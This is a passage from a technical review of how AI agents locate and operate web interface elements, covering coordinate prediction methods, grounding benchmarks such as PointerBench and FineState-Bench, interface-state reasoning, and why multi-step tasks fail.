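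Wang and colleagues assigned the pairs to each direction in turn, so that every direction got both fast and slow ones. They trained otherwise identical models on web screenshots and tested them on ScreenSpot-Pro. The model with the original arrangement scored 29.2%, and the model with the new one scored 29.4%. The imbalance exists, but it explained almost none of the errors in this test. The developers of Qwen3-VL independently adopted nearly the same remedy.

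A second change helped more. A model that writes "523" has to derive that number from a position signal that contains no digits. Wang and colleagues added a few extra tokens that work like the marks on a ruler. Each one has the text of a pixel coordinate and the position signal of the patch at that coordinate. The model can find the nearest mark, copy its number and add a small remainder. If each visual token covers 28 pixels and there is a mark at every eighth token, the marks are at 0, 224, 448 and so on, and the model can get 523 by adding 75 to 448. The remainder never exceeds 224 on any size of screen.

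The model that had scored 29.4% reached 32.1% with these marks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on the same web data, scored 37.2% with the marks and 34.6% without them. On the ordinary screenshots of the original ScreenSpot, the marks added less than one point in both cases. Converting positions to numbers therefore causes errors, mainly on screens larger than those in training, but it accounts for only a few points of a much larger shortfall.

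Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures*, went further and scrambled the position signals. If Qwen2.5-VL had then guessed at random, its answers for different scrambles would have spread over the whole screen. Instead they clustered around a few favourite points, on average only 0.16 of the screen's diagonal apart. (Tao and colleagues give 0.52 as the figure for random points. That looks too high, since random points on a 16:9 screen are about 0.36 of a diagonal apart, but the clustering is clear either way.)

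They suspect that the same thing happens in milder form on very large screenshots, where position signals may become less reliable. To correct for it, they ran the model with both normal and scrambled position signals, then lowered the probability of digits that were likely in the scrambled runs. The gains on ScreenSpot-Pro were small, from 11.6% to 13.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 18.5% to 19.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The experiment shows what the model does without usable position information, but not that a lack of such information is a common reason for misses on normal screenshots.

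### Coordinates as text

Most models generate a click position as ordinary text, one token at a time. Some give the position in pixels, while others use a relative scale from 0 to 1000, where 500 is the middle of the screen. On a screen 3840 pixels wide, one unit of that scale is 3.84 pixels, so rounding alone would rarely cause a miss on a 24-pixel icon.

A more serious concern is how models learn to write these numbers. Ordinary training uses a loss called cross-entropy, which for each token is

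L = −log P(correct token)

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, not on how far away the wrong ones are. Suppose the correct x-coordinate is 523 and two models are predicting the first digit. Both give 5 a probability of 0.6, but one puts the other 0.4 on 4 and the other puts it on 9. Both have a loss of about 0.51, although the first model's likely mistake is a click 100 pixels off and the second's is a click 400 pixels off.

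The position of the digit also matters. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) models an error of one in the hundreds digit as a shift of 100 pixels and the same error in the units digit as a shift of one pixel, but cross-entropy does not account for this difference.

*PanoGrounder* (2025), which deals with finding objects in three-dimensional scenes, adds a loss that does take distance into account:

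L = ω Σ P(x) |X − x|

X is the correct digit, P(x) is the probability that the model gives to digit x, and ω is a weight, such as 100 for the hundreds place. In the example above, the first model now has a loss of 100 × 0.4 × 1 = 40 and the second has 100 × 0.4 × 4 = 160. The measure is still imperfect because it treats each digit separately. If the correct value is 500 and the model confidently writes 499, all three digits are wrong and the losses add up to 199, although the value is off by only one.

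The best available test goes against this explanation for bad clicks, although it looks convincing. Zhang and colleagues tried giving partial credit to digits near the right one and weighting hundreds, tens and units differently. Both methods helped, if at all, only with little training data and small batches. With millions of examples and batches of 2,048, neither made a significant difference. A model with enough examples can apparently learn the order of the numbers even though its loss function doesn't account for it.

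Zhang and colleagues also gave each of 1,000 screen intervals its own new token, so that the model could output a position without spelling it out in digits. Performance was poor, and training sometimes collapsed. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit suggest that digits work better because a language model has already learned something about numerical order from ordinary text, while a new position token starts with no meaning.

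### Choosing a patch instead of writing a number

*GUI-Actor* (2025) removes text coordinates altogether, citing three problems with them. Nothing directly connects the coordinates to the part of the image they refer to. Training usually accepts only a single point as correct, although a click anywhere on the button would work. The coordinates are also much more precise than the image patches from which the model has to derive them.

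The GUI-Actor model finds a target as follows:

1. Where it would normally write coordinates, it writes one special token. The model's internal state at that token, h, summarises what it is looking for.
2. An extra layer lets the patches exchange information, so that patches belonging to the same button come to have similar representations.
3. Two small networks convert h into a vector z and each patch i into a vector z_i of the same length d.
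4. The model scores each patch by how well it matches and turns the scores into shares that add up to one: a_i = exp(z·z_i/√d) / Σ exp(z·z_k/√d), where the sum covers all patches k.
5. The click goes to the region with the highest share.

In training, every patch that overlaps the target's box counts as correct. If n patches overlap it, each has a target share p_i of about 1/n. The loss Σ p_i log(p_i/a_i), where a_i is the share of the model's attention on patch i, is smallest when the model spreads its attention about evenly over exactly those patches.

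GUI-Actor's main comparison used Qwen2-VL-7B and the same training data for every model. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Actor scored 40.7%, while a model trained to write a point scored 15.6% and one trained to write a box scored 13.8%. On the web pages of ScreenSpot, GUI-Actor found 85.4% of icons, compared with 75.2% for the point-writing model, but it found text targets slightly less often, at 91.3% compared with 92.6%.

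The 25-point gap probably overstates how much accuracy a model loses by writing coordinates as text. UGround and UI-TARS-7B build on the same general model and write coordinates as text, and with different training data they scored 31.1% and 35.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller difference in *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding*, where they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B both ways on 100,000 examples with matched settings. The version that wrote coordinates averaged 61.6% over five benchmarks, and the coordinate-free version averaged 65.3%.

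Wu and colleagues then had the coordinate-free model search in four steps, from the whole screen to a group of elements to the target. At each step the model receives a weighted average of the patches it has just attended to. The stepwise search raised the average score to 68.1%, adding 3.1 points on ScreenSpot-Pro but only 0.3 on ScreenSpot-V2.

A coordinate-free model still has to turn a patch into a point. Wu and colleagues reduce the rounding error by averaging the centres of the best patch and its eight neighbours, weighted by the model's attention. In the earlier example, the centres of neighbouring patches are 42 pixels apart on the real screen. If one patch has 60% of the attention and the patch to its right has 40%, the model clicks about 17 pixels to the right of the first patch's centre.

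In another experiment, GUI-Actor froze Qwen2-VL-7B and trained only the newly added parts, about 103 million parameters. This raised the model's score from 1.6% to 22.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro and from 55.3% to 73.5% on ScreenSpot. Since the original weights had not changed, the model must already have contained a good deal of information about where controls were, which it could not express as coordinates. Training the whole model raised the scores further, to 40.7% and 88.3%, so its processing of interfaces had room to improve too.

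### What photographs and captions leave out

Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit note that vision encoders usually learn by matching images to their text descriptions. This matching requires little precision about position, and a caption for a screenshot is unlikely to mention the small gear icon in its corner. Datasets made for grounding instead label individual elements. Wang and colleagues report that UGround's training data has about 8 million labelled elements on 775,000 screenshots, or roughly ten per screenshot.

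Ordinary pretraining may therefore teach a model to recognise interface elements without teaching it to locate them. Qwen2-VL-7B fits this description. It found 35.2% of text targets and 25.7% of icons on ScreenSpot's web pages, while UGround, which starts from the same model, found 90.9% of the text targets and 84.0% of the icons. But none of these studies varied the amount of photographs and captions in pretraining while keeping everything else the same, so they don't confirm this explanation.

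Training on web pages can also introduce a positional bias. Zhang and colleagues found that screenshots from several large web collections had almost no buttons on the right-hand side, probably because sites tend to put their menus on the left. They divided the screen into a 50 × 50 grid and drew training targets evenly from its cells. In a mixture with 30% web data, this raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 31.5% to 33.1%, while accuracy on the easier ScreenSpot-V2 fell from 85.8% to 85.5%.

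### PointerBench

In October 2026 a benchmark appeared that removes the problem of shrunken screenshots almost entirely. Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *PointerBench*, made 1,500 screenshots of just 1024 × 768 pixels, each with one instruction. The screenshots show spreadsheets, documents and professional applications, so the results don't come from ordinary web pages, although many web applications have similar controls. There are three suites of 500 tasks:

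- **Sheets** asks for spreadsheet cells and headers, but also for thin targets such as the line a user drags to make a column wider.
- **Text** asks for words, single characters, punctuation marks and caret positions (the places between characters where a typing cursor can go). In 134 of the tasks the model has to draw a box around a piece of text. The documents are in six languages.
- **Pro** asks for icons, text and other controls in 100 applications, with five tasks for each.

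A click is correct if it falls inside the target. A box is correct if it covers at least 90% of the target and at least 70% of the box lies on the target. The median target in the Text suite has the area of a square about 15 pixels wide, compared with about 32 pixels in Pro and 41 in Sheets.

Sacco and colleagues tested 37 general systems and 39 configurations of specialised models. The table lists some of them, with the general models above the specialised ones.

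| Model | Sheets (%) | Text (%) | Pro (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.8 | 63.2 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.8 | 53.4 | 82.0 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4 | 31.4 | 75.8 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP | 68.4 | 34.0 | 75.4 | 59.3 |
| GTA1-32B | 65.0 | 29.6 | 70.2 | 54.9 |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 64.2 | 25.8 | 73.6 | 54.5 |

The best "specialised" configuration uses a general model, Qwen3-VL-32B. A system called MVP runs the model on several views of the screenshot and combines the answers. Without MVP, the model averaged 50.7%.

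The Text suite was the hardest for nearly every strong model, and accuracy depended heavily on how fine the target was.

| Model | Words (%) | Characters (%) | Caret positions (%) | Boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2 | 70.4 | 64.7 | 56.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.9 | 51.9 | 62.6 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.8 | 48.1 | 51.9 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP | 69.6 | 18.5 | 34.2 | 0.0 |
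| GTA1-32B | 70.5 | 11.1 | 22.5 | 0.0 |

For Claude Fable 5, accuracy falls steadily from words to characters to caret positions. The other models did better on caret positions than on characters, which may be partly because some caret tasks are fairly easy, such as those that ask for the start of a line or the end of a paragraph. When the caret had to go right before, right after or between words, no leading general model exceeded 50% and the specialised ones stayed below 24%. There were also only 27 character tasks, so one task changes a score by almost four points.

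These specialised configurations score zero on boxes because they produce a point and can't draw a box, so they automatically fail 134 of the 500 Text tasks. On the 366 tasks that ask for a point, Claude Fable 5 gets 74.6% right and Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP gets 46.4%, which is still a large gap but smaller than the gap between their headline scores.

Target size explains only part of the difficulty. Across models and suites, accuracy was 10.7 points higher on the largest quarter of targets than on the smallest quarter. Shape also matters. Even Claude Fable 5, which found every cell and header, hit only 78.1% of the thin lines for resizing rows. In Pro, icons made up 38% of the tasks but 57.3% of the failures of four leading models. Many of those failures probably come from failing to interpret the icon, which better visual perception would not fix.

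More reasoning often raised scores. Going from no reasoning to a medium amount raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average from 51.6% to 72.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 67.5% to 77.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 68.7% to 66.9% with a little reasoning but rose to 72.2% with more. The picture and the model stayed the same in each comparison, so some misplaced clicks must come from how the model uses the visual information it already has.

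On PointerBench, the coordinate-free GUI-Actor-7B averaged 33.4% and UGround-V1-7B, which writes coordinates, averaged 33.7%, but GUI-Actor is well ahead on ScreenSpot-Pro. Perhaps choosing a patch helps most on large screens and less when the target is a line or gap narrower than the patch.

### The right place on the wrong scale

Some of the lowest scores on PointerBench largely reflect the coordinate format of the answers, not where the model meant to click. The instructions to general models required absolute pixel coordinates and ruled out normalised ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max mostly used a normalised 0–1000 scale anyway, and the benchmark treated their answers as pixels.

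On a 1024 × 768 screen, an answer (u, v) on the 0–1000 scale converts to pixels like this:

x = 1.024u,  y = 0.768v

If the target is at pixel (600, 600), a model that locates it perfectly but uses the 0–1000 scale writes (586, 781). Read as pixels, this puts the click 14 pixels too far left and 181 pixels too low, below the bottom of the screen. For a target 100 pixels from the top, the click lands 30 pixels too low. With this error, the model is likely to hit only targets that are very near the top or unusually tall.

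Sacco and colleagues converted the answers of three models and scored them again.

| Model | Official score (%) | After rescaling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.1 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 2.8 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 1.5 | 31.9 |

When its answers are converted to the right scale, Gemini 3.7 Flash scores about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. The official ranking keeps the low scores because an agent has to be able to execute an answer as written. That is reasonable as a test of following instructions, and a real agent would have clicked in the wrong place. But a few lines of code can fix a wrong scale, while poor grounding may need retraining or a separate model.

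Coordinate scale also complicates the comparison between general and specialised models, because Sacco and colleagues let each specialised model use the prompt and scale it was trained with. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, tested with its own conventions, scored 50.7%. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, tested as a general model that had to use absolute pixels, scored 2.1%. Sacco and colleagues report no rescaled score for the larger model, but a wrong scale is a more likely explanation than a larger model from the same family being unable to find things on a screen.

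## What must a model know about web interfaces besides where things are?

A model that can click any element accurately still has to decide whether clicking is the right action. This requires structured interface reasoning, which means working out how the parts of a page relate and what state each is in. The model has to match labels to fields, recognise disabled controls and active filters, and account for options hidden in a closed menu or scroll area. It also has to know whether a dialog blocks the rest of the page, and when the page has reached the state the user asked for.

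### A filter panel, worked through

Suppose a truck rental site has a filter panel beside its results, and the user wants the cheapest automatic truck for Saturday. The table lists ways the agent can go wrong even when it can find every control.

| Part of the panel | What the model must work out | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Two date boxes with the label "Return" between them | Which box the label belongs to | Typing the return date into the pick-up box |
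| A grey "Apply" button | The button is disabled until the user enters a town | Clicking it repeatedly |
| A closed section headed "Vehicle" | The truck sizes are inside | Deciding that the site has no size filter |
| An "Automatic only" switch, already on | The filter is already active | Turning it off |
| A newsletter box over part of the page | Whether the panel still responds | Clicking on a panel that can't respond |
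| Results that change only after "Apply" | The prices still belong to the old search | Choosing a truck from the old list |

A model is asked to find the cheapest automatic truck on a site where the "automatic" filter is already on from an earlier search. It reads "automatic" in the task and clicks the exact centre of the matching switch, which turns the filter off. The results now include manual trucks, and when the model sorts by price, it picks one that is cheaper than any automatic. Better grounding would not have helped, because the right action was to leave the switch alone.

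### Switches that are already right

*See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make this mistake on screenshots of mobile apps. Each screenshot contains a switch, checkbox or similar control, and comes with two opposite instructions. If notifications are on, "turn off notifications" requires a click, while "turn on notifications" requires the model to report that the task is complete. The test set has 8,184 cases, half of which require a click.

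The table covers only the cases in which the setting was already right.

| Model | Clicked anyway (%) | Hit the switch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.1 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 20.7 | 6.3 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 48.3 | 17.6 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 64.1 | 28.7 |

When a switch was already set correctly, GPT-5 often decided to click it instead of stopping, but it rarely hit the switch, so the setting usually stayed correct. OS-Atlas-7B, a specialised model, had better aim and undid the correct setting in more than a quarter of these cases. Giving GPT-5 a better grounder without improving its decisions would probably have made it undo more correct settings.

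Some of these errors occur because the model doesn't check the switch's state. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt to pay attention to it, GPT-5's needless clicks fell from 36.1% to 15.0%. When they told models the current state, Qwen2-VL-72B's needless clicks fell from 20.7% to 7.7%, but OS-Atlas-7B's fell only from 64.1% to 61.7%. OS-Atlas-7B apparently had trouble using the information as well as seeing it.

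Training worked better than prompting for the smaller models. Four of them learned to compare the current state with the requested one, and all four then stopped correctly in at least 96% of cases. That figure may be too high, because two AI models had labelled the switches and a manual check of 200 samples found only 91% of the state labels correct. The trained models may have learned some of the labellers' mistakes. Qwen2-VL-72B was one of the labellers, which may also have raised its own score.

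### GUI Knowledge Bench

In *GUI Knowledge Bench*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure knowledge of interfaces separately from grounding. They wrote 3,483 questions covering 292 applications on the web, Android, iOS, macOS, Windows and Linux. When a question concerned a particular control, they marked that control on the screenshot so the model didn't have to find it. The model picks from a list of options or answers yes, no or unknown.

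The questions cover three kinds of knowledge:

- **Interface knowledge** is about what a control does, what state it is in and what the layout implies, such as which of two cities is the departure point.
- **Interaction knowledge** is about actions. The model picks the screenshot that would follow an action, or works out which action turned one screenshot into the next.
- **Procedure knowledge** is about whether a series of screenshots shows a completed task, and in what order a task's steps should go.

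People wrote the first questions about interface knowledge, and GPT-5 produced more. The researchers then removed any that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could answer without the screenshot and checked the rest by hand. The scores below are for 2025 models and combine all six platforms, so they may not match performance on web pages alone.

| Question | o3 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
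| What does this control do? | 84.1 | 81.5 | 77.5 |
| What state is the interface in? | 83.0 | 74.8 | 69.3 |
| What does the layout imply? | 88.4 | 82.6 | 80.0 |
| What will this action lead to? | 74.8 | 49.8 | 61.7 |
| What type of action was it? | 76.0 | 70.2 | 64.9 |
| What were the action's details? | 45.8 | 43.3 | 39.0 |
| Is the task complete? | 69.5 | 70.3 | 62.2 |
| What order do the steps go in? | 95.5 | 91.6 | 85.4 |

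Shi and colleagues conclude that models can generally identify what controls do but are weaker on system state, interaction conventions and task progress. The gap on system state is clear for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but it is only about one point for o3, the best model overall.

Models score lowest on the details of an action, but this may not mean they lack knowledge. The wrong options included click positions near the right one, drags in the opposite direction and text with small typing errors. Telling the options apart takes close visual comparison, even when the positions are marked on the screenshot.

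Errors about task progress are easier to interpret. In one example, the task was to remove the Freeform app from the Mac's Dock, but the screenshots showed somebody removing a different app. o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all answered that the task was complete. In another example, a box in Safari announced new features, and models wrongly answered that it blocked the icons behind it. On a website, an agent that made this mistake might waste a step closing the box. If it instead failed to recognize that a box was blocking the page, it would keep clicking on a page that can't respond.

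Multiple-choice questions probably overstate how much models would know in use, since a web page doesn't list possible interpretations. On the interface questions, o3 scored about 85% with options and about 56% when it had to write its own answers, which other models judged. Some of that drop may come from questions that make little sense without their options, such as those asking which of several statements is true.

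The benchmark also includes a specialised model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and the general model it was trained from, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The specialised model was better at judging whether a task was complete (38.7% compared with 16.2%) but worse at identifying what a control does (59.5% compared with 67.8%). It scored 22.2% on predicting the result of an action, below the 25% expected from guessing among four screenshots. It may have had trouble with the question format, and Shi and colleagues suspect that training for whole tasks made it worse at following instructions of this kind.

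### From answering questions to completing tasks

Shi and colleagues tested the link between knowledge and task success by giving UI-TARS-1.5-7B written plans for OSWorld's desktop tasks. Its success rate rose from 24.8% without a plan to 27.6% with plans by GPT-4o, 28.2% with plans by people and 30.8% with plans by o3. Knowing the procedure helped, but the model still failed most tasks.

Researchers also turned 39 of the benchmark's questions into short tasks. One uses a web search page with a region filter set to "Japan" but switched off. The question is whether the results are restricted to Japan, and the task is to restrict them, which takes one click. Five models attempted both versions. Whenever a model answered a question wrongly, it also failed the matching task. When it answered correctly, it completed the task between 0% and 20% of the time, depending on the model.

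Shi and colleagues conclude from this that interface knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for success. The experiment clearly supports "not sufficient", but it is weak evidence for "necessary". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao-V-Pro failed every task, so their failures after wrong answers are not evidence that knowledge affects success. The other three models succeeded so rarely that a few wrong answers would probably have coincided with failures even if knowledge had no effect.

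The task prompt also required absolute pixel coordinates, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may have failed because it used the wrong scale, as a later Gemini model did on PointerBench.

### Setting a control to an exact value

Some controls require a model to know where on them to act. Suppose the truck site's price slider runs from $0 to $200 and occupies the screen from x = 100 to x = 500. To set a maximum of $80, the agent must drop the handle at

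x = 100 + 400 × 80/200 = 260

Every point on the slider is a correct answer to "Where is the price slider?", but only points near 260 give the right price.

Ji, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FineState-Bench*, tested this with 2,209 screenshots, of which 701 show web pages. The controls are of 23 types, including sliders, checkboxes, tabs and date pickers. For each screenshot, the model gives one point to locate the control and another to operate it. The benchmark has four scores:

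1. **Locating the control:** the first point falls inside the control as it appears now.
2. **Finding the part to operate:** the second point falls on the part that changes the setting.
3. **Locating the control in its goal state:** the first point falls inside the control as it would appear after the change, and the control's state matches the goal.
4. **Setting the exact state:** the second point falls on the correct part after the change, and the control's state matches the goal.

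These are results on web pages for five of the eight models, all from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Located the control (%) | Set the exact state (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UGround-7B (specialised) | 62.0 | 32.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0 | 11.8 |
| OS-Atlas-7B (specialised) | 33.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.2 | 1.9 |

UGround-7B had the best exact-state score of the eight models, and the best general model scored only about a third as high. On web pages, each model's exact-state score equals its score for finding the part to operate. Ji and colleagues take this to mean that models usually achieve the right state when they hit the right part. But the screenshots are still images, so no control moved, and the resulting states come from annotations. The exact-state score therefore seems to add little to the test of whether the model picked the right spot.

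The gap between finding a control and operating it depends on the type of control. UGround found 96.7% of steppers (controls with plus and minus buttons) and hit the right part of 80.0%. It found 82.1% of sliders but never hit the right part. To set a slider, the model must convert a value into a position, whereas a stepper's buttons show what they do.

Strict scoring may also explain some of the gap. When two people marked the part to operate, the median overlap between their boxes was only 68%. In the breakdown by type, every model scored zero even at locating date pickers and drop-down menus, which looks more like a fault in the data or scoring than a lack of ability.

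Ji and colleagues gave models hints to test how much of the failure came from models failing to locate the target. A helper model described the target and drew a box around the part to operate, and the tested model received both. With these hints, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 14.9 points on average across the three platforms and two helper models. Its score on web pages rose from 11.8% to 27.2% when it wrote its own hints and to 26.6% when GPT-4o wrote them. A description alone raised its web score by only 0.1 points, while a box alone raised it to 24.7%.

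Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed about 73% of the web cases with this help. We can't attribute all of those failures to a lack of interface knowledge, because either Gemini or another model predicted the boxes, and they could be wrong. Boxes drawn by people would have better separated failures caused by missing knowledge from those caused by wrong boxes.

The benchmark's first version, *FineState-Bench* (2025), identified visual localisation rather than planning as the main obstacle for agents. But setting one control on a still image requires hardly any planning, so these tests can't show that planning matters less than localisation on whole web tasks.

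### Information the model never receives

A model sometimes appears not to understand an interface because the agent's software left out information the model needed. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source agents for web, desktop and mobile software. All the failures came from the tools that connect the model to the screen, and 88 arose while the tools were observing the interface.

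The web agent SeeAct once needed a table column called "topics", which a user could reach by scrolling the table sideways. The agent's view didn't show that the table could scroll, so it repeatedly concluded that nothing matched and then stopped. With another agent, taking a screenshot closed a drop-down menu before the model could choose an option, so the agent kept reopening it. Other agents' tools kept describing the page underneath a dialog without reporting the dialog.

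A model could know exactly how scroll areas, menus and dialogs work and still fail in these situations. Shao and colleagues collected only failures caused by tools, so it is unclear how often these happen compared with errors by the model itself.

### Does page code supply the missing structure?

HTML can specify many of these relationships directly. A label can identify the field it belongs to, a button can have a "disabled" attribute, and a menu can have an attribute that records whether it is open. With this information, a model doesn't have to infer from spacing which box the "Return" label belongs to, or from a shade of grey whether the "Apply" button works.

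A page's code can be incomplete or out of date. A developer can build a switch from plain boxes and show its state only by colour. Even for a standard checkbox, the HTML attribute "checked" records only whether the box started out ticked, and doesn't change when a user clicks it. An agent that reads only this attribute could click a filter to turn it on when it is already on, and so turn it off. The accessibility tree would normally give the current state. But if results change only after the user clicks "Apply", that rule is usually in the site's scripts and may not appear in either the HTML elements or the accessibility tree.

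*TUR[K]INGBENCH* (Xu, Kordi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from pages that were not designed to test AI. Its 158 tasks come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay. The tasks' pages, which also contain the instructions, average 16,800 tokens and 15.6 fields. The score combines different measures for text, checkboxes and other fields. Leaving every field unchanged scored 7.8%. A program that entered the human workers' answers scored 100%, so the software for filling in the pages worked.

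GPT-4, accessed in January 2024, received either the whole page's HTML or only a few lines around the current field. In a third condition, the version with vision also received a screenshot.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Nearby HTML (%) | Whole page (%) | Whole page and screenshot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 35.7 | 41.1 |
| 7 | 21.3 | 39.3 | 41.7 |

Giving the model the rest of the page, beyond the lines near a field, didn't help at all with one example but nearly doubled the score with seven, while the screenshot added only 2.4 points. The model may have needed examples before it could use the page's structure, though the page's ordinary text may have mattered more. Instructions typically come at the top, so the lines near a field would often leave them out. Xu and colleagues did not report a test using the full text without HTML tags, which would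 have helped settle this.

Many errors on these pages also had little to do with interfaces. One of the researchers checked 134 of GPT-4o's answers and judged 54 wrong. In one, the model had accepted "discernible" as a word that describes "modernity". The models also received the names of the fields to fill in, which made the interface part of the task easier.

*FormFactory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models documents such as résumés and asked them to fill in web forms from screenshots. Over whole forms, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 70.7% of the values correctly but clicked the right field only 0.4% of the time. The 70.7% doesn't show whether the model can match labels to fields, because a value counted as correct wherever it appeared in the model's output. For example, a return date in the pick-up box would have counted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that scores would probably be much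 lower if each value had to be in its own field.

Page code can also be too long to use. One browser agent that Shao and colleagues examined could turn a single page into more than 530,000 tokens for a model with a limit of 128,000. Even when the code fits, it doesn't help every model. In the WorkArena tests, full HTML helped the stronger models but lowered Qwen3-VL-235B's score, perhaps because it mostly gave that model more text to search.

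In Shao and colleagues' collection, agents that relied only on page structure failed mostly in the planning phase, where they treated a new DOM snapshot as evidence of progress on the task.

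## Why do tasks fail when the individual clicks are right?

Most web tasks take several actions, so an agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail often. If each action succeeds independently with probability p and a single mistake ruins the task, an agent completes a task of n actions with probability

P = pⁿ

The earlier figure of 60% for ten steps at 95% accuracy came from this formula (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer workflows. For a task with 318 actions, the formula gives a success rate of about 4% at 99% accuracy per action (0.99³¹⁸ ≈ 0.04). By the same formula, an agent would need to get 99.8% of its actions right to complete half of such tasks.

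The formula misleads because it assumes that an agent can never repair a mistake. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per action becomes

p + (1 − p)r

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, effective accuracy is 0.999, and the agent completes 73% of the 318-action tasks instead of 4%.

Errors also cluster. An agent that makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 98% of actions right on the other half still averages 99%. But it completes about half of its 318-action tasks, because all its mistakes fall in the other half. Within a single run, one wrong belief can make the task fail even if every later click is right. For example, the agent may think it has saved a form when it hasn't.

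### Planning, state tracking, verification and recovery

Planning includes deciding when to ask the user for help. One OSWorld 2.0 task is to fill in a US student visa application on a self-hosted website. Some of the financial evidence is missing, so the agent should ask the user for it. Weaker agents submitted the application incomplete.

An agent also has to keep track of what it has learned and done. In another task, the agent claims expenses on a site called ExpenseFlow, using rules from a guide, receipts from an email account and charges from a bank's website. Claude Opus 4.7 retained much of this information across many pages, but submitted the claim with some incorrect amounts and attachment details.

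Verification means checking whether an action had the intended effect. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in ServiceNow's office software that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times. The page showed "No Results" and never changed.

An agent can notice a problem without going back to fix it. In a purchase-order task, new chat messages change the budget and the permitted suppliers after the agent has started work. Agents often kept decisions they had made under the old rules, even after reading the new ones.

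Failures like these probably explain many of the live tasks that GPT-4V could not complete even when a person did the grounding.

### When a model trusts its own history

Verification can fail even on a task that needs only one click. In *Tuning Qwen2.5-VL to Improve Its Web Interaction Skills*, Yakovleva, Pärssinen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to click described elements on 430 saved web pages. The model received screenshots with a mouse cursor drawn on them, but no page code. One command moved the mouse, and another clicked at its current position.

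The model could move the mouse several times before clicking, so it could check where the cursor had landed. The first click ended the task and counted as correct if the cursor was inside the target's box. The model attempted each task five times.

In some runs the model also received its history, meaning its earlier reasoning and actions on the same task. Some runs included checking instructions, which told the model to locate the target and the cursor and compare the two before acting. The table gives success rates for natural requests such as "Switch the website's language to English".

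| What the model received | Original model (%) | After stage 1 (%) | After stage 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking instructions, no history | 91 | 94 | not reported |
| Checking instructions and history | 87 | 91 | 94 |
| History, no checking instructions | 86 | 91 | 94 |

When the requests were simpler and named the text on the target, the original model scored 92% without its history and 87% with it. The model doesn't need its history for a single click, since the current screenshot shows both the target and the cursor. But the history includes the model's plan to move the mouse to the target, and Yakovleva and colleagues found that the model tended to proceed as if its actions had worked. The checking instructions barely helped.

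They then trained the model in two stages. Both used self-distillation, in which one copy of a model learns to match the output probabilities of another copy, called the teacher. People didn't have to write example answers.

Stage 1 taught the model to compare the cursor with the target. The student received only the task and the screenshot, and learned to match the answers of a teacher whose prompt included the correct action and the exact coordinates of the cursor and target. The student's accuracy at choosing between moving and clicking rose from 79% to 94%, close to the teacher's 99%.

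Stage 2 trained the model to keep checking the screen when it also had its history. The teacher was now the stage 1 model, which received the checking instructions but no history. The student received the history but not the instructions, so to match the teacher, it had to check the cursor without being instructed to, instead of relying on its earlier expectations.

Stage 2 had a large effect on recovery. When the first mouse move missed the target, the original model corrected it and then clicked successfully only 1.9% of the time. The rate was 0% after stage 1 and 35% after stage 2. (Yakovleva and colleagues describe these as percentages of tasks, but their confidence intervals fit a smaller group of about 180 runs for each trained model, which is roughly how many first moves would have missed.)

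If about 8% of first moves missed, correcting 35% of those misses would add about three percentage points to the success rate, which matches the improvement from 91% to 94% between the two stages. Stage 2 therefore seems to have helped by teaching the model to look again and correct its misses, rather than by making its first move more accurate.

If clicks succeed or fail independently, raising per-click accuracy from 86% to 94% would raise success on a ten-click task from 22% to 54%. Nobody has tested that here, and the pages were static copies on which the task ended at the click. The model learned to check the cursor before clicking, but it never had to work out whether a click had the intended effect. Agents that move and click in a single command can't check the cursor first.

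### Can models tell what an action changed?

To check an action's effect, a model has to compare the screen before and after it. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested this with recordings of people doing office work on a Linux desktop, so the results don't come from ordinary websites.

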